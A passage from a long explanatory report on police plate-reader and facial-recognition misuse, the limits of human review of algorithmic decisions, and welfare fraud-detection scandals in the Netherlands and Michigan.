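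The ACLU, which recommends keeping data for only 48 hours, calls the shorter default a possible step forward but worries about the exception for evidence. The exception is narrow if detectives can save only the sightings that matter to a case. But if every search tied to a case number preserves all its results, the system could keep records of many innocent drivers indefinitely. Norfolk already has a similar loophole. Virginia law requires the city to delete plate data after 21 days, but the police department believes this limit does not cover data officers have downloaded.

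Audit Assistance has produced the most visible results. In August, Savannah, Georgia, fired four police officers and two civilian employees after the tool flagged their searches. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that the department accused them of looking up friends and relatives and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. The mayor wrote that "the safeguards worked," and the city referred all six cases to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation.

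*Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (Croft, 2026) describes other Georgia cases that had come to light in July. Richmond County fired three deputies, who now face criminal charges. In Conyers, police arrested a police dispatch supervisor after an audit found that she had allegedly used Flock more than 30 times for private reasons. An investigator in a district attorney's office allegedly ran more than 60 searches in three weeks through an account from his old job at a sheriff's office. It isn't clear that the access-tracking tool led to every case, because some departments mention only "an audit" or an investigation.

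These cases show that the tool finds misuse that departments had missed, but not how much it misses. The ACLU points out that the same arrests could mean Flock is catching 95% of offenders or 5%. An evaluator could measure this by having people review a random sample of searches and checking how many of the improper ones the software had flagged. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, told the Post that departments should not let the tool replace human auditors until such evidence exists.

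False alarms matter too, especially once an alert can lock an officer out. During the Norfolk hunt, officers searched for one car nearly 900 times, and an alert based only on searches per plate would flag that as extreme obsession. Counting each officer's searches separately would work better, since many officers shared those searches. Flock won't disclose its criteria because it says abusers would learn to avoid them. That argument is reasonable, but an outside tester could see the criteria in confidence.

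As of early December 2026, the deadline is less than a month away, and it is hard to tell how close Flock is to meeting it. By August, more than a third of its customers had adopted the audit tool, which left well over 4,000 of the about 7,000 police agencies on the system without it. Flock does not appear to have published a newer figure. The lockout is even less certain, because Langley's announcement promised it without giving a date, while the Post reported that Flock was still considering it.

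### When the alert goes to the abuser

An audit alert goes to the department's Flock administrator, who in some towns is the police chief. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, searched for his former girlfriend's car in the middle of the night. Under the new controls, a chief who did this and was also the administrator would receive the alert about himself, and would presumably review the lockout if the system locked him out. Giving the job to a subordinate helps only if the subordinate would report the boss. An administrator who sees the alerts can also work out roughly which searches trigger them.

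When the Post raised this problem, Langley said he hoped that mayors and city managers, now that they were aware of the issue, would push for regular audits or supervision by an outside police agency. Some may, but the departments that most need someone else to check their searches are those whose town officials have not been paying attention.

Flock could instead require every customer to name a second person, outside the police, who receives a copy of each alert. This would be ordinary separation of duties. Chiefs would object that a town official might learn about live investigations, though an alert could identify the officer and the pattern without naming the suspect. Sheriffs are a harder case because voters elect most of them and no town manager supervises them, so their alerts would have to go to a county board or a state agency.

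A town can also end its contract. The campaign group DeFlock counted more than 50 agencies and communities that cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts, or switched off cameras, in the first seven and a half months of 2026 (cited in Watford, 2026). The council in Dunwoody, Georgia, renewed its contract after hearing residents' objections. Cancelling removes the town's own cameras and any help they gave in finding stolen cars, but residents still pass the next town's cameras when they drive there.

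### What outsiders could see in the logs

For a while, the public could check police searches in a way no department had planned. When an outside officer searched a town's cameras, Flock recorded the search in that town's network log, so one town could release a log covering officers in hundreds of agencies. Researchers obtained such a log from Danville, Illinois, and WHRO based its study of 200,000 Virginia searches on records from a single county.

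Have I Been Flocked, the website where the chief's former girlfriend discovered his searches, collected these logs. Drivers could enter their plate and see who had looked it up. The site also gives each officer a page of statistics. According to van Pelt's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, the chief's page lists 2,707 searches for only 42 plates over 101 active days, including 411 searches for one plate. He gave just four different reasons, one of which was "005".

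One of the site's measures captures how widely an officer's searches spread across the day. It runs from 0 to 3.18. Since 3.18 is the natural logarithm of 24, the measure is apparently Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread:

H = −Σ pₕ ln pₕ

Here pₕ is the share of the officer's searches that fall in hour h of the day. An officer who searches only between 9 and 10 in the morning scores 0, and one who spreads searches evenly over an eight-hour shift scores 2.08. The chief scored 2.71, equivalent to an even spread over 15 hours. A deputy in Echols County, Georgia, whom state agents also charged with misuse, scored 2.79, equivalent to an even spread over about 16 hours.

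A high score can have an innocent explanation. An officer who rotates between day and night shifts will score high over several months. So will an account that several people share, and the site uses the measure mainly to detect such accounts. Van Pelt concedes that it is much easier to find a pattern after an arrest than before one, and that another officer in the same department had more warning signs than the chief. The statistics are a good way to choose whose searches to examine first, but they can't establish why anyone searched.

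Flock then removed officers' names and licence plates from the network logs, citing officer safety. A department can still review its own officers' searches, but it can no longer see which officers from other departments are searching its cameras. A woman who suspects her ex-husband of tracking her can no longer look for her plate in another town's log.

An unredacted log could reveal to a suspect that detectives were looking for him, or expose a witness. But Flock could have replaced each name and plate with a random code that stayed the same throughout the log. Outsiders could still see that one officer had looked up one car 411 times and ask the department to explain why. Victims could no longer look themselves up unless a trusted body, such as a state auditor, held the key and answered their requests.

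### State laws and the gap in Idaho

The Policing Project found that thirteen states require departments to audit their officers' use of plate readers, and at least eight have made misuse a crime. Georgia, one of the eight, treats misuse as a misdemeanour "of a high and aggravated nature", and its towns can refer cases to the state's own bureau of investigation. This probably helps explain why so many of the known arrests are in Georgia.

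Idaho has no specific offence for misusing licence-plate searches, so when the sheriff of Jerome County repeatedly searched for his wife's car, prosecutors had to look for another law that he had broken. The state's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, wrote in February 2026 that his office could not prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. He is now working with legislators to close what he calls a "gap in the law". The county's new sheriff asked The Washington Post what would deter others if the man who abused the system faced no consequences.

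Prosecutors elsewhere have charged officers with stalking or computer crime without needing a plate-reader law. A specific offence of misusing plate readers mainly helps when an officer has watched someone without threatening or contacting them.

Virginia's more detailed law lets police search only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or investigating a crime when they have reasonable suspicion that it took place. Agencies must report the purposes of their searches to the state police. In the first months after the law took effect, officers still gave variations on "suspicious" or "suspect" as the reason for more than 1,800 searches, and WHRO traced over 500 of them to one deputy in Northampton County. The sheriff there accepted that the entries were too general but said the searches were for drug investigations. He added that his office audits searches every month and has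 never referred a deputy for breaking the rules.

Soyfer, the lawyer in the Norfolk case, argues that the Virginia law leaves enforcement to each department and sets no real consequences for individual officers. A bill proposed by Pennsylvania legislators from both parties would create civil penalties for improper searches and let victims sue. Victims could do so even if the police chief and the local prosecutor did nothing, but they would first have to learn about the searches.

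Congress has mostly asked questions. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded documents from Flock in August. Hawley chaired a hearing in September. He invited Flock's chief executive, who did not appear, according to Figueroa (2026), in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*. House Republicans have proposed restricting federal agencies' use of such systems and barring local police from buying plate readers with federal money. Neither proposal would change how an officer searches a camera that a town paid for with its own money.

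### Whether police should need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. The legal dispute is over whether looking up a plate counts as a "search". A lookup generally does if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* relies on a 1983 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Knotts*, which held that people who drive on public roads reveal their direction and stops to anyone watching. On this view, a camera records only what a police officer on the pavement would see. The challengers rely on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the court recognised an expectation of privacy in the whole of a person's movements. An officer on the pavement could not remember every car that passed for a month, or later work out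 where one of them had been.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many sightings add up to a record of someone's life. Norfolk's police chief told the city council in 2023 that it would be difficult to drive any distance without passing a camera. The cameras photographed Lee Schmidt, one of the two residents who sued, 475 times in about four and a half months, or between three and four times a day. In January 2026 Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city because the cameras did not capture all, or nearly all, of people's movements. He wrote that this may change as networks grow, but that in Norfolk the answer is "not today" (quoted in WHRO, 2026).

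The residents appealed in February to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states. In 2021 that court struck down Baltimore's use of aircraft to record movements across the city, and the residents argue that Norfolk is doing the same from the ground. The ACLU, EFF and the Policing Project filed supporting briefs in April. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December.

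A Supreme Court ruling this year may help them. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the police used a geofence warrant, which makes a company such as Google identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. The justices held that this was a search and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, as Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reports. EFF and the Institute for Justice think the reasoning could extend to plate readers. But phones record location far more continuously than roadside cameras, so the Fourth Circuit could accept *Chatrie* and still rule for Norfolk.

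Other judges have split. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy who had looked up a car, apparently only because it had a California plate. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected her reasoning and held that Flock provides only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment. Lewis also declined to speculate about what the cameras might do in future.

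Commentators disagree about the trend. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) considers the challengers unlikely to win, and reports that state and federal courts have almost uniformly found that these searches don't involve the Fourth Amendment. Most rulings so far favour the police. The Fourth Circuit's decision will carry more weight than any trial judge's ruling, because lower courts in five states must follow it.

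Apart from the constitutional question, the two sides disagree about whether a warrant rule would be wise. The Institute for Justice (2026) dismissed Flock's August changes as "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for. EFF wants police to get at least a warrant before searching past records for a particular vehicle. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology firms, says plate searches are usually urgent and waiting for a judge could delay the response to a threat. Flock says it is not "capable" of requiring warrants and is not responsible for doing so.

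Quinn's objection is strongest for live alerts about a stolen car or a kidnapped child, which EFF's demand doesn't cover. It is weaker for searches of a month of past movements, and American law already lets police act without a warrant in an emergency. Flock is building an emergency bypass for case codes, with a review afterwards, and could presumably do the same for warrant numbers. A warrant requirement would hinder routine investigations more than emergencies, because detectives often use plate searches to gather enough evidence to ask for a warrant in the first place.

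A warrant rule would do less to prevent stalking than its supporters sometimes imply. Officers who look up their former partners are already breaking the rules, and they would break this one too unless the software refused to search without a verified warrant. The usual penalty for an unconstitutional search is that prosecutors can't use the evidence. That matters to a detective who wants a conviction, but not to an officer who only wants to know where his ex-wife is.

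## Police facial recognition in New York and Britain: required checks that were not done

A licence-plate search nearly always finds the car whose plate the officer typed in, so the main risk is that the officer had no proper reason to look for it. A face search can harm an innocent person even when the officer has a good reason, because the software returns people who look like the suspect, and the suspect may not be among them. Police forces therefore tell staff to check each result and find other evidence before arresting anyone. In November 2026, official inspectors in New York and Britain both reported weaknesses in how police supervise these searches.

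### How a face search works

A search starts with a *probe image*, a picture of someone the police want to identify, often a still from a security camera. British police call this kind of search *retrospective facial recognition* because they do it after an incident (*Police use of facial recognition*, government factsheet, 2025). *Live* facial recognition scans people walking past a camera for faces on a watchlist.

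The software turns the face in the probe image into a string of numbers and compares it with the numbers for every photograph in a *gallery* of known people. New York's gallery consists of arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). British forces mostly search the custody photographs in the Police National Database. Each comparison produces a *similarity score*. The software discards photographs that score below a threshold and ranks the rest in a *candidate list*.

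A lower threshold finds more culprits whose photographs are old or blurred, but it also lets in more strangers. The number of strangers grows with the gallery:

expected false candidates ≈ photographs in the gallery × chance that a stranger's photograph passes the threshold

If each photograph has a one in two million chance of a false match, a search of ten million photographs would return about five wrong people. If the police have never photographed the culprit, everyone on the list is the wrong person, and a high match score does not rule that out.

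An examiner then compares the faces side by side and decides whether any candidate is worth passing to the detective. The detective should treat the name as a tip and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face, such as phone records, a stolen item or a link to the scene.

An operator can spoil the search at any of these steps. In 2019 Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology reported that New York officers had edited probe images and searched with pictures of people who were not the suspect. Officers looking for a man who resembled the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a picture of Harrelson, according to techyes' *The NYPD uses altered images in its facial recognition system*. The search returned a match, and police later arrested the matched man for petty theft. He may have been the thief, but the match was no evidence of it because the software had compared his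 face with Harrelson's.

Editing is harder to judge. Brightening a dark photograph may help the software find features that are really there, but pasting in another person's mouth creates a face that no real person has. An auditor would need both the original and the edited picture to tell which kind of edit was made.

### The arrest of Trevis Williams

Trevis Williams spent two days in custody in April 2025 because a face search had picked him out. *How the N.Y.P.D.'s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man in Jail* (Maria Cramer and Kashmir Hill, The New York Times, 2025) reconstructs the investigation. A woman in Manhattan had reported that a delivery man exposed himself to her. Police ran a grainy still from a security video through the software, which returned six candidates, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. An examiner picked Williams as a possible match, with a warning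 that this was not enough for an arrest. A detective then showed the woman a set of photographs that included his, and she said she was confident he was the man.

The man she had described was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. His phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. His lawyer says in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was elsewhere. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. Williams said he still thinks about how close he came to having to register as a sex offender.

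The detective tried to confirm the computer's match with a photo line-up, which is a poor test of a face search. The software matched Williams to the man in the video because they looked alike, and a witness who saw that man is likely to pick Williams for the same reason. Williams's height and whereabouts were independent evidence, and checking either would probably have cleared him before the arrest.

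In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by a man its police had wrongly arrested after a face search. The city's officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a photo line-up held directly after one. They must first find other evidence linking the person to the crime.

NYPD officials call facial recognition an "important tool" that has helped close violent cases, and say they never use it as the sole cause for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition technology*. Williams's case is consistent with that claim, because police also had the woman's identification. The claim would be more reassuring if the department required the additional evidence to be independent of the facial recognition match.

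On the known facts, the Williams case looks more like poor practice than misuse. The examiner gave the required warning, and the detective took a further step that police have long considered acceptable. It would be misuse if the detective noticed the eight-inch difference in height and went ahead anyway. Legal Aid, the city's main provider of free criminal defence, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. The true number is probably higher, because Legal Aid doesn't represent every defendant and defence lawyers don't always learn that police ran a search.

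### Searches through other agencies

NYPD policy limits ordinary searches to the department's own gallery. An officer who wants to search other photographs needs approval, for that case and a stated reason, from the chief of department, the chief of detectives or the deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism. If the use is new, the department must also add it to its published policy.

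In a letter to the city's inspector general for the police, the Legal Aid Society (2025) alleged that some officers had bypassed this rule. When the department's official facial recognition section found no match, a separate group, the Special Activities Unit, allegedly obtained one by other means. The Legal Aid Society also accused the police of using the fire department as a proxy.

The fire department allegation draws on the case of Zuhdi Ahmed, a 21-year-old student at the City University of New York. Police arrested him over an incident at a protest, and prosecutors charged him with aggravated harassment, a misdemeanour. The photographs used to identify him came from his high school formal, a school play and his graduation, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. None was an arrest or parole photograph. The City,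 a local news site, reported that a fire marshal had run the search with software from Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photographs from the internet. Judge Valentina Morales dismissed the case two months after the arrest, and her ruling described emails between the police detective and the fire marshal.

If Legal Aid is right, this is misuse unless one of the three senior officials gave approval, so an investigator should ask for the approval record first. The rule is specific, and an officer who turns to another agency after the official section has failed can hardly claim not to know it. A fire marshal's search is also recorded by the fire department or its vendor, so a supervisor auditing every search on the NYPD's own system would not see it.

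The department has admitted to lapses only in general terms. At a council hearing in February 2025, before Legal Aid wrote its letter, Council Member Tiffany Cabán asked whether the police had ever breached their rules on surveillance technology. Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber distinguished computer security breaches from policy breaches and acknowledged that officers had not always followed policy perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025).

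### What New York's disclosure law can reach

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020, requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology. The policy must cover what the technology can do, who may use it, whether officers need a court's permission, how long the police keep the data and which outside agencies can see it. The inspector general for the police, who is part of the city's Department of Investigation, audits compliance every year. The city council strengthened the law in 2025, and the NYPD revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply.

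The inspector general's latest report, released on 17 November 2026, covers facial recognition and reproduces Legal Aid's letter about the Williams case. According to The Chief, the report found that the NYPD largely complies with the POST Act but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for face searches. Nadia Shihata, the Department of Investigation's commissioner, said the police could strengthen transparency and control. The NYPD says it is reviewing the report, and Legal Aid says the findings confirm its concerns.

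The inspector general had similarly found in 2022 that the facial recognition policy largely met the Act's requirements but gave minimal information about how the police used the technology, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. A police department can keep passing this kind of audit while its searches remain poorly supervised, because the Act mainly governs what the department publishes. The Act sets no standard for face comparisons and gives wrongly arrested people no remedy. The inspector general can only recommend changes.

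In most individual cases, gaps in training are evidence against misuse, because an examiner who was never taught to distrust a blurred image had less reason to know it was unreliable. Poor record keeping makes misuse harder to establish or rule out. If a file omits who compared the faces or why they chose one candidate, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the examiner was careless or dishonest.

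### Britain's inspections and a biased algorithm

British police run face searches on a far larger scale than most forces elsewhere. They ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and 291,341 in the year to March 2026. The second figure comes from the police inspectorate's November 2026 inspection, as summarised in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software and has an interest in persuading readers to pay for careful comparison. About 74% of that year's searches returned at least one possible match, so somebody had to compare faces in roughly 215,000 cases.

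The inspectorate had itself encouraged this growth. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and recommended that they check the images from every investigation against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT as data shows 250K* (2025).

In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published tests showing that the Police National Database's facial recognition algorithm was biased. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, searched for people whose photos were not in the set being searched and counted how often the software still returned a possible match. At one setting, it did so in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

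The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* expresses confidence that training and manual checks protect the public from the bias. The police reissued their guidance to trained users, and the Home Office asked the inspectorate to find out how searches worked in practice.

Police leaders had known of the bias for over a year. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025) that the National Police Chiefs' Council had raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In its *Statement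 on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

The police chose the threshold knowing what effect it would have. Police leaders can argue that a missed match may leave a rapist free, and that a false candidate does little harm if an examiner rejects it. This argument is serious, but it depends entirely on how well examiners do their job.

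According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that officers in some forces had in some cases relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them sufficiently. Forces also held custody photographs that they should have deleted. CaraComp adds that police did not always record their searches. That would be the most serious finding for anyone trying to trace misuse, but it relies on CaraComp's account.

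Officers who rely too heavily on a match are probably poorly trained or overworked, unless they skipped a check on purpose. Keeping old photographs is closer to misuse. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping custody photographs of people who were not convicted was unlawful, so forces have had well over a decade's notice. Each photograph wrongly kept also puts one more person at risk of a false match.

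The Information Commissioner's Office audited five forces and also found that they followed the rules less well for retrospective searches than for live ones, according to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026). This may be partly because live deployments are more visible. They happen in public streets, with officers, signs and often protesters, while retrospective searches happen at a desk. Live systems also have published results. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police judged 2,067 of its 2,077 live alerts to be correct, with a threshold of 0.6. Those results are little guide to the accuracy of retrospective searches, which often start from much worse pictures and use a far bigger gallery.

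In Scotland, almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, and the national police force had no specific policy on them. This figure is very different from the inspectorate's 74%, but the two may count different things, since a candidate that the software returns becomes a lead only if someone thinks it worth pursuing. If so, a large majority of the software's suggestions are useless, and examiners have to stay alert for the few that matter while rejecting the rest.

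In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office announced new legislation and an independent watchdog. Until Parliament passes the legislation, the main protection against a false match is the person who reviews it.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than most people think, and a candidate list makes it harder because the software has already removed everyone who looks obviously different. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) gave people candidate lists from the system that Australia used to screen passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who did this work every day were no more accurate than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training,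 were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

Automation bias adds to the difficulty. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment in which several hundred volunteers rated how alike pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers distinguished matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well with the labels, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match if it was already labelled as one.

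The effect was equally strong when the earlier judgement supposedly came from a person. This is a problem for supervisory review, because a supervisor who sees that an examiner has chosen Candidate 3 is in much the same position as the volunteers. Warning supervisors about computers won't help. The same effect may help explain why the two-person check at ETS upheld so many implausible results in the English-test affair.

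Reviewers also struggle to notice bias. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow its recommendations as those advised by a system designed to be fair. Hiring is a different task from comparing faces, but the result weakens the Home Office's claim that manual checks protect the public from a biased algorithm. An examiner who sees one candidate list at a time cannot tell that false candidates are far more common for Black people.

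Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks such findings undermine regulation that relies on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. As a result, he argued, a promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned review works, and to submit that evidence to public scrutiny, before they could use the tool.

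The British case closely fits Green's argument. Police went back to a threshold they knew produced biased results, and the Home Office pointed confidently to manual safeguards before anyone had inspected how well they worked. Examiners may have rejected nearly all the false candidates, but the Home Office did not yet have the inspectors' findings to confirm this.

There is also good evidence that people and software can do better together. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) compared how examiners and several algorithms rated the same pairs of faces. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners had time, training and tools, and they did not see the algorithm's answer first. Their mistakes therefore differed from the software's,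 and averaging cancelled some of them out.

Whether people make their own judgement before or after seeing an AI's advice seems to matter outside face matching too. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than when it came after.

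*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The best face-matching algorithms now outperform most untrained people, so asking an ordinary officer to approve or reject a match may well add errors. A specialist examiner is more likely to help.

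These results support changing how human review is done, not dropping it, since a person can notice things that no face matcher considers, such as a suspect being eight inches too tall. An examiner could record a judgement of each candidate before seeing the scores or the candidate's criminal record. A second examiner could then do the same without knowing the first one's choice, much as EU rules on biometric identification call for separate confirmation by two people. Both changes would take staff time but no new software.

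A police force could also test its own examiners. Airport security managers test X-ray screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the images and counting how many the screeners spot. A force could mix in searches for people it knows are not in the gallery and count how often an examiner still picks someone. If examiners picked someone in 2 of 100 such searches, the Home Office's confidence would look reasonable. If they did so in 30, the force would have strong grounds to raise the threshold, and it would know this before a detective showed a witness another stranger's photograph.

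## Welfare agencies that accused people of fraud by machine

Welfare agencies in the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia have wrongly accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a detective who trusts a bad face match harms one person at a time. No caseworker had to break a rule for this to happen. Managers chose what the system would flag and what staff would do to the people it flagged. In these cases the agency that deployed the system is at fault, and it also holds most of the evidence.

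### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Dutch parents who work or study can claim an allowance towards childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the difference later. Honest parents often get these estimates wrong. In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs had used people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. That year the authority began using a *risk classification model*, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as a system that scored applications for the allowance by their risk of being inaccurate.

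The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it scored each new one. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check. The official received no explanation of the score and knew only that the computer had picked this family. Volunteers in the face-matching experiments were in a similar position when they saw someone else's answer first.

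One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). A foreign citizen could therefore get a higher risk score than a Dutch applicant whose form was otherwise identical. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory. The tax authority had some reason to ask about status, because foreign citizens qualify for the allowance only if they live in the country legally. But it could have asked about legal residence directly, without marking every foreigner as a higher risk.

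A mother with Dutch and Moroccan passports is a Dutch citizen, so the yes/no citizenship field would have counted in her favour. Many accounts nevertheless say that dual nationality raised the score, including a news article in the AI Incident Database that also lists low income as a risk indicator. The confusion may arise because the tax authority also held data on dual nationality. The regulator found that in 2018 the authority still had the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch people on file, more than four years after it should have deleted the data. Deleting the citizenship field would not have guaranteed equal treatment, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can correlate with nationality and act as *proxies* for it.

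A model trained on an agency's own checks can also confirm the agency's suspicions. Suppose citizens and non-citizens each submit 10,000 forms, and 10% of each group's forms contain an error. Officials check 1,000 forms from non-citizens and 200 from citizens, so they find 100 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. If the training data count every unchecked form as correct, non-citizens will appear to make five times as many errors.

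Officials did the worst harm after selecting a family. They could stop the allowance during an investigation and demand papers going back years. If proof was missing for part of a claim, they often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might owe all €10,000. Officials also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, often largely because the debt was big, and then refused them a payment plan. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

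Parents could appeal, but for years, until October 2019, the Council of State ruled that the all-or-nothing approach was lawful. The council is the country's highest administrative court and had more power than any other overseer to stop the practice.

The model caused only part of the scandal. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* traces it to the authority's whole way of working. Chermaine Leysner, a mother whose story appears in an article in the AI Incident Database, received a demand for more than €100,000 in 2012, a year before the model came into use. Officials also picked families by hand. In 2014 they stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents because they suspected the Eindhoven childminding agency those parents used.

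The Eindhoven case revealed the wider practice. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. Meanwhile the parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for documents. The data protection regulator then investigated and found that the model used citizenship. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and Mark Rutte's government resigned a month later.

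Until 2017, senior officials could argue that they were applying a harsh law that the courts had approved. That defence is much weaker for what they did after their own lawyer told them they were in the wrong. It never covered their use of the citizenship field, which no court had asked for.

### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Even a fair and fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them commit fraud. A model flags 80% of the 2,000 fraudsters and 5% of the 98,000 honest claimants:

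guilty share of those flagged = 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 4,900) = 1,600 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 25%

Three out of four flagged people are honest. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the model classifies almost 95% of claimants correctly, although a model that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of them.

This model is useful for choosing which files to open. An investigator who checks the 6,500 flagged files can find 1,600 frauds, while 6,500 files drawn at random would contain about 130. The agency misuses the same model if it reverses the burden of proof, by writing to all 6,500 people and treating anyone who cannot disprove the accusation as guilty. Some honest people will have moved house or thrown away their payslips. If a third of the honest group fail to clear themselves, the agency will wrongly punish about 1,600 people, as many as there are fraudsters on the list. If nobody manages to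 reply, three quarters of its findings will be false.

Rarer events make the problem worse. If 3 claimants in 1,000 committed fraud and the model's flag rates stayed the same, fewer than 5% of the flagged people would be guilty. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American government's model for scoring children's risk, which had to predict an event about that rare. The model's main score was 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked cases by risk. The auditors considered this score inflated because it mostly reflected correct rankings of the great majority of children who were never at risk. At the threshold in use, the model missed about one in four of the children it should have flagged.

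### Michigan's automatic accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency issued fraud findings with no caseworker involved. It had good reasons to want better fraud detection. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), state unemployment peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that the agency might be missing overpayments. In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million.

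MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with other records, such as wage reports from employers. A mismatch could result from fraud, a typing error or an employer's mistake. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked, and issued a fraud finding if no answer arrived within about ten days. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum. A lawsuit filed in 2015 alleged that the system created some false mismatches by spreading a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week, including weeks without work.

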